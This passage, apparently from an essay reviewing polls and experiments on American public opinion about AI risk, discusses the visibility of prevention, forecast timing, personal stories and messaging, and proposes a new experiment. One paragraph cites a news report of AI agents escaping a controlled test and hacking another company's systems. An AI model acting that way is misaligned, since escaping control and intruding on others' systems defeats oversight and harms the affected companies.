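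Lists can also inflate concern about harms that people seldom think of. In October, 33% of Americans said there was a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, but the pollsters had listed that risk for them, along with hacking, job losses and growing inequality. Few of those 33% can have considered extinction their main political concern if AI as a whole usually ranks well below the cost of living.

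On a trade-off question in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important for the US to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. In the same week, most respondents in the CBS poll thought the US must develop AI faster than China. Many Americans apparently want both, but choose safety when they have to pick one.

Respondents weren't told how large the sacrifice would be, either in this question or in Lundgren and Tallberg's. They could prefer safety to innovation without knowing whether that meant a month's delay to a new chatbot or ten more years without a cure for a disease. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, so support for a slowdown might fall below 55% if respondents were told that new treatments would arrive later.

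Jacobs and Matthews avoided this problem in their pension survey by describing the tax rises and benefit cuts that would begin at once. A survey about AI could measure how much people would pay, which asking only for approval can't reveal, by naming a yearly tax and varying its size at random. If support fell much faster as the tax rose among people who feel safe than among people who feel at risk, the first group's concern for society would be real, but they wouldn't pay much to act on it.

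Opposing a data centre comes closest to giving up a known benefit. CBS News' earlier polling found that more people thought a data centre would be good for local tax revenue than bad, but majorities still don't want one. Support for a general halt is weaker. In the poll that Axios describes, 49% supported a moratorium on building data centres, 16% opposed it, 27% were neutral and 8% didn't know.

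Votes are even harder to win, because voters have to weigh every issue at once. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in the November 2026 midterms, but not the most important issue. Most people who opposed data centres voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having one in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. An opinion can therefore have majority support in both parties without changing most votes.

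### What politicians gain from prevention

Even politicians who share the public's concern may gain little from acting on it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US presidential election results with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster, but not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. A government that wants to be re-elected will therefore spend too little on preparedness.

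Prevention earns little credit, as the worked case shows. Imagine that 100 countries each adopt the measure, which cuts the probability of harm from 10% to 8%. Ninety of them would have escaped the harm anyway, the measure prevents it in two, and it still happens in eight. Voters in the 92 countries that escape harm can't tell whether the measure protected them, while voters in the other eight see that their government spent their money and failed. If the harm is 20 years away, the politicians who paid for the measure will probably have left office before anyone knows whether the harm occurred.

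Relief avoids these problems because its recipients know that they received it and when. Caring about society doesn't guarantee support for prevention, because sociotropic voters judge by what they can see happening to the country and might reward relief as readily as selfish voters do.

AI differs from floods and hurricanes in ways that could help politicians who favour prevention. Regulation mostly imposes its first costs on companies rather than taxpayers, though customers may pay later. Warning signs have also been easy to see. The Straits Times mentions the OpenAI agents that escaped a controlled test in the summer of 2026 and hacked into another company's systems. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Voters who have seen a small failure may give politicians more credit for preventing a larger one.

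Governments should also have less incentive to wait and offer relief when the possible outcomes are the worst ones. A government can promise to support people who lose their jobs to AI, and based on Healy and Malhotra's findings, it might gain more votes from that than from preventing the losses. It can't offer relief after human extinction or a permanent loss of control. This removes the more popular alternative to prevention, but it doesn't make prevention more visible to voters.

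People know roughly what a flood does and what a dam is for, but they also disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe and which measures would prevent it. They don't know which politicians to reward either. In the October poll, 26% of Americans trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 19% the Republicans, but 49% trusted neither. When Annenberg asked in the spring whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Donald Trump, 24% said she would have done about the same on AI regulation, the largest such share for any issue in the survey.

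Data centres give politicians something visible to oppose. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas made them a central part of their campaigns and won, though the exit polls can't establish that this was why they won. A candidate who blocks a data centre can show voters the empty site before the next election, but one who funds research on keeping AI under control has no comparable result to show, even if the research does more to reduce the long-run risk.

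## Experiments that change how near the risk seems

If people give little for prevention because a harm seems remote, they should give more once it seems close. Psychologists call this remoteness psychological distance. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds: an event can be far off in time, far away in space, something that happens to other people, or unlikely. Most research on psychological distance draws on construal level theory, which holds that people picture distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. A concrete picture of losing one's job in two years should therefore alarm people more than a vague idea of unemployment in 2060.

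In the worked case, an earlier date for the harm raises the discount factor, a victim who resembles the person raises expected personal exposure (e), and a harm that seems more likely raises p. Each change should increase what the person would pay.

The evidence for this prediction was mixed before anyone tested it on AI. Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood point out in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* that researchers had not carefully measured the theory's basic effects in large samples. Powdthavee and colleagues review studies of climate change, which generally find that people who see the problem as close do more about it, though some find no link or the opposite one. One explanation for the mixed findings is that most people already see climate change as real and immediate.

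### Telling people when AI will take jobs

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang varied the forecast date at which AI might replace workers. They randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Three groups read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a control group read no forecast. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that the survey took place in March 2024 and that the text described experts' predictions that AI and robots could replace software engineers, legal clerks, teachers, nurses and many others.

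Someone who fully believed these dates and discounted at 3% a year would value the measure in the worked case at about $4,710 if the harm were due in 2026, $4,190 if it were due in 2030 and $1,730 if it were due in 2060.

Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, said how worried they were about losing work, and rated several policies. The shorter timelines did not generally increase worry about job loss. They also did not increase support for limits on automation, retraining money or a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Reading any forecast raised concern about unemployment caused by technology, compared with the control group, but did not change policy preferences.

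UC Merced's news report says that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious". But it also says that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, and that people who read about imminent breakthroughs were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant dates. The safest reading is that the forecast itself slightly raised worry and the date made little difference.

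### Why the dates mattered so little

UC Merced describes the rise in concern as modest but gives no figure. The sample size can be used to estimate roughly what the experiment could detect. If the four groups were equal, each had 610 people, and a comparison between two of them would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). That is about 8 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. The experiment would have missed a difference of 4 points about 70% of the time.

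The experiment would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as that in Jacobs and Matthews's pension survey, though. That effect was 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale, or a third of a standard deviation if the standard deviation was a typical 0.3. So the date of AI's arrival could matter a little for policy support, but a short text about it doesn't have as large an effect as the pension brief did.

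A better explanation is that participants didn't believe the forecasts. According to UC Merced, the forecasts did not meaningfully change how soon participants expected job losses, although some people predicted them somewhat sooner. If a forecast brought a person's expected date forward by two years, the payment in the worked case would rise by about 6% at a 3% discount rate, from $2,770 to about $2,940. Few surveys could detect such a small change in support. The experiment therefore shows that a brief forecast barely changes expectations, but not what people would support if they came to expect mass job losses within two years.

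Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have worried people more because it seemed more credible. That is plausible, but one group's result can be statistically significant when another's is not, even if the two hardly differ.

Many participants may also have expected AI to arrive soon anyway. According to Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety*, in 2023 the median American thought human-level AI was five years away. At a 3% discount rate, moving a harm from five years away to two raises its weight by only 9%. People who already expected AI by 2028 should have reacted most to the 2060 forecast and become less worried, but that group's worry rose. They may have paid more attention to the list of threatened professions than to the date.

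Participants may have worried about other people's jobs but thought their own were safe, although recent surveys suggest that many workers see some personal risk. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that the average US worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. In an Ipsos survey from June 2026, published by Groundwork Collaborative, only 10% of workers earning less than $50,000 and 5% of high earners said that AI would replace their jobs. The two results are compatible, since workers can see a 20% chance of losing their jobs without expecting to lose them.

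An experiment by the economists Golin and Rauh provides better evidence that personal risk matters. They told workers how likely people in their own occupation were to lose their jobs, which changed workers' preferred levels of taxes and handouts. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a review of such experiments, describes the change as more support for redistribution. The effects came mostly from workers who learned that their risk was higher than they had thought. Zhang's earlier experiments gave workers information about automation in general and did not change their views on welfare.

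Golin and Rauh's participants also became more likely to say they would join a union, but not more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation. They responded to a greater personal risk by seeking shared rather than private protection. This goes against the pattern in the private–public goods games, although retraining takes far more effort than buying protection in a game. By contrast, workers in a study by Lergetporer and colleagues, also summarised in *Beliefs about Bots*, underestimated how easily machines could do their jobs and changed their training plans when they learned more.

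The choice of policies is a less likely explanation for why support didn't rise in Menon and Zhang's study. A basic income and retraining don't prevent job losses, but a limit on automation would prevent at least some, and support for that didn't rise either.

A nearer date can also make a slow remedy seem useless. A person who believes that AI will take most office jobs in two years has little reason to support a retraining programme that takes three years to set up. In the model, the nearer date raises the discount factor but lowers r, the effect of the measure, and the two changes may cancel out. Beliefs about employers could also make retraining seem less useful. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes people who expect companies to replace human skills simply to save money. They may doubt that any new skill would be safe for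 long.

Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test whether participants found the forecasts credible or how they weighed AI's economic costs and benefits. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by repeating the forecasts and asking participants about both, as well as how well they think each policy would work.

### Stories about one's own life

Besides giving a risk a date, researchers can try to bring it closer by having people imagine it in their own lives. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their lives after some event. It uses a person's answers about their circumstances to write an opening, then suggests short continuations as the person writes. In one experiment with 1,007 Americans, some wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to government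 training grants. In another, with 894 participants, some wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily routine. Neither experiment was about AI risk, although the cyberattack resembles the failure of shared infrastructure in the earlier examples.

Ashkinaze and colleagues compared these writers with people who read an expert-written story on the same subject and with people who used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the differences between the groups, measured in standard deviations.

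| Effect of writing a personal story | Science funding | Satellite cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Feels closer, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Feels closer, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| More policy support, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| More policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

The stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but policy support rose several times as much for satellites as for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject divides people less. They also measured support differently, with two questions about science and seven sliders about satellites, so the difference may come partly from the questions. People who knew little about a subject generally responded more, so the effect could be smaller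 for AI, which most people have heard a lot about.

These results are more encouraging than Menon and Zhang's. The stories mainly reduced the number of people who felt the issue had very little to do with their lives. In the model, this means raising e for people whose e was very low. However, participants gave up nothing by expressing support at the end of a writing exercise.

Powdthavee and colleagues assigned American parents to read about two climate futures in 2050 in a factual report, a letter from an unnamed future person, or a letter that an AI system wrote in the name of their own child. Both kinds of letter increased empathic concern for future generations. Neither had a detectable effect on support for a package of climate policies or on whether parents gave a real 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The estimated increase in the share who donated was 3 to 4 percentage points,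 but the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 2 points to a rise of about 10.

The main analysis covers only the 1,654 parents who read about both futures. Of these, 659 read the factual report and 480 read a letter from their child. Parents who gave up on a letter may differ from those who finished it, so the groups may no longer have been fully comparable. The letters also made the desirable future seem less likely. A parent might well feel closer to a child living in 2050 while losing hope of helping them.

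### Does catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Critics often argue that warnings about human extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. All were in the United States, apart from 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Participants read five headlines with short introductions on one of three topics, which were AI as a threat to humanity, present harms such as bias and misinformation, and AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines.

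In the largest experiment, participants rated catastrophe as clearly less likely than present harms and AI as less capable of causing it, but they thought the impact would be similar if either occurred. This suggests that people discount catastrophe mainly because they think it is less likely, not because they consider it less serious. But the question about likelihood covered only the next ten years, so a low rating could mean either that a participant doubted a catastrophe would ever happen or that they expected one later, such as in 2045.

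Headlines about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a 5-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on concern about present harms was inconsistent. In the first experiment, participants who read about catastrophe also thought AI more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

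Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make readers stop caring about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about competition for attention, because participants could rate both kinds of harm highly, while newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time for debate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that warnings about the future could still affect which harms institutions study, fund and regulate, even if the public worries about all of them.

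The experiments provide little evidence about willingness to act. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about a petition and AI policies, but the article reports only participants' ratings of how capable AI was of causing each harm, how likely the harm was and how much it would matter. A person's rating of AI's dangers may rise from 2 to 2.3 without that person becoming willing to pay to reduce them.

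Longer discussions may change beliefs more than headlines do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that after a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI that develops unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. Estimates rose more among people who were less familiar with the subject. But there was no comparison group, and people who attend such an event are not typical of the public. Their initial estimate was also very high. In the model, a person who acted on a rise from 50% to 70% would offer two-fifths more.

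### The case for talking about jobs and children

If catastrophe seems too remote to move people, campaigners could talk about harms closer to people's everyday lives. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* as a way to win support for AI regulation in general. They argue that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI.

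An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. It used maxdiff, the same ranking method as Blue Rose Research, with 15 questions of four messages each. Participants judged which messages would make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction had a modest score, and inequality, mental health and existential risk scored lower. Existential risk had the lowest average and ranked last or second to last in most groups.

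The case for talking about relationships is based partly on a separate survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Sixty percent of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might develop a romantic relationship with an AI.

The evidence for mental health is weaker. One of the three messages, about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real, scored low enough to pull down the theme's average. The other two averaged about zero, which means people chose them as the best and the worst about equally often. Trippenbach and colleagues rely more on the rise in online searches about AI and suicide in August 2025, after news coverage of a teenager's death. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time, though they had stayed near zero after earlier warnings about extinction.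 The researchers warn that search data are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting political activity.

A ranking also doesn't show whether any message would make people act. The ranking of the 18 messages would be the same whether the best persuaded one reader in a thousand to sign a petition and the worst one in two thousand, or the best persuaded half of readers and the worst a quarter.

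The ranking also doesn't show that people respond to harms that might reach them personally, because concern for others, or for the country, would explain it better than self-interest. Messages about jobs and children did best among people aged 65 and over with adult children, few of whom can have feared for their own jobs. People without children ranked messages about children second. Trippenbach and colleagues consider the "World Guardians" one of the easiest groups to mobilise. People in this group feel that their own jobs are fairly safe but worry about future generations. They were the most likely of all the groups in the five-country survey to say that there isn't enough AI regulation (60%).

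Concern about one's own job may even make people less likely to act politically. Focus group participants cared deeply about work but rarely connected the threat to their jobs with political action, and they often thought retraining was their own responsibility. In the model, retraining is an attempt to raise s. ScienceBlog reports a British experiment with 1,202 people in which those who read that AI would destroy more jobs than it creates were less willing to engage politically with AI than those who read that it would create more than it destroys. Because there were two opposite stories, the gap could also mean that the good news made people more willing to engage.

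### From near harms to distant ones

People who support a measure against a near harm may not support one against a distant harm, and many popular measures would do nothing about distant harms. An age limit for chatbots may protect teenagers, but it wouldn't affect whether people lose control of a more advanced system. In the worked case, r would be zero for loss of control however many people supported the age limit. A basic income would help people who lost their jobs to AI, but it wouldn't make AI safer.

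Trippenbach and colleagues recognise this problem. They answer that a scandal over a chatbot's role in a suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against more serious dangers, much as concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy came together as environmental policy. They present this as a possible route, not a prediction, and warn that campaigns could end in symbolic bans or parental controls that calm the public without giving regulators new powers.

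The argument is strongest where one rule covers both immediate and distant harms. An independent auditor who checks whether a chatbot encourages self-harm could also check whether a model tries to evade its developers' control, provided the law requires both tests and the auditor knows how to carry them out. People could then support the rule because of the immediate harm alone. They would have to care about the distant harm to support an expensive measure that is useful only against a catastrophe, such as a long pause in development.

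*From Catastrophic to Concrete* does not test whether messages about jobs or children change how much people value reducing the risk of catastrophe. Researchers could show some people those messages and others messages about catastrophe, then ask both groups how much they would pay for a measure that reduced only the risk of catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read about catastrophe still worried about present harms, which suggests that campaigners need not choose between the two subjects.

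### Separating exposure from protection

Few recent experiments on AI vary what people expect to happen to them personally, and none appears to vary both their exposure and their ability to protect themselves. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, a study on the programme of an April 2026 conference, corrects people's beliefs about their own risk of losing work to automation and measures their support for public policies. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) comes closer to testing private protection. Participants risk a data leak when they use an AI system that personalises its recommendations, then say how much they would pay for a guarantee against a leak in the next round. The guarantee protects only the buyer, and the harm comes within the same session.

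An experiment that separated the two beliefs would keep the harm and the delay the same for everyone. Suppose each participant is due to receive $20 in a year, and there is a 50% chance that the AI system managing the accounts will fail. If it fails, some participants have an 80% chance of being affected and others have a 20% chance, and those affected lose the $20. Half of the people at each level of exposure, chosen at random, have free private cover that repays 75% of the loss. The group can adopt a public safeguard that halves the chance of failure.

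| | 80% exposed | 20% exposed |
|---|---|---|
| No private cover: average loss | $8.00 | $2.00 |
| No private cover: value of the safeguard | $4.00 | $1.00 |
| 75% covered: average loss | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| 75% covered: value of the safeguard | $1.00 | $0.25 |

These values ignore the year's delay, which lowers them all by the same proportion.

The choice must cost participants money without giving anyone a reason to free-ride. So each participant receives another $10 today and states the highest price per person at which they would want the group to buy the safeguard. A computer then picks one participant and one price at random. If that participant's limit is at least as high as the price, everyone pays that price and the group gets the safeguard. Participants do best by stating their true limit, because it can affect whether the group buys but not the price.

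Low exposure and private cover each reduce the safeguard's value from $4 to $1. If people reacted only to their average loss, those with high exposure and cover would offer as much as those with low exposure and no cover. If the people with cover offered much less, feeling protected might itself be lowering their offers, as Szasz's argument about buying safety implies. But a dislike of large losses could produce the same gap, since people with cover have a 40% chance of losing $5 and the others have a 10% chance of losing $20. Researchers could check this by asking participants what they would pay to halve each risk for themselves alone.

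The design would also measure how much people care about others. If every group contains equal numbers of all four types and everyone knows it, the safeguard is worth an average of $1.56 per member. A purely sociotropic person would offer that amount whatever their type, while a purely self-interested person would offer between $0.25 and $4, depending on their type. The gap between the offers of the most and least threatened types would be (1 − w) × $3.75, where w is the weight people put on society's losses. If the gap were $1.50, w would be 0.6.

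Half of the groups could play the same game without any mention of AI, to test whether people react differently when AI causes the failure. Even with this comparison, a game with $20 at stake and a one-year wait is very different from the prospect of losing a career in 2045.

A survey of workers could bring the design closer to real AI risks. Researchers could tell some workers the estimated chance of job loss in their occupation, as Golin and Rauh did, and separately offer some a paid retraining place if AI took their jobs. All the workers would then vote on a prevention measure with a stated yearly tax. The information would have to be about losing work, not just about AI being able to do some of it, because workers in highly exposed occupations tend to expect higher earnings and better job prospects, according to *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The vote would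 be hypothetical, unlike the charge in the game.

The survey would need about 6,300 workers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two of the four groups. That is feasible, since Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and the economy. The researchers should also ask participants afterwards when they expect the harm, how likely they think it is to reach them, and how much of the loss they could avoid. Otherwise, if support didn't change, the researchers wouldn't know whether participants thought the information was irrelevant or didn't believe it.
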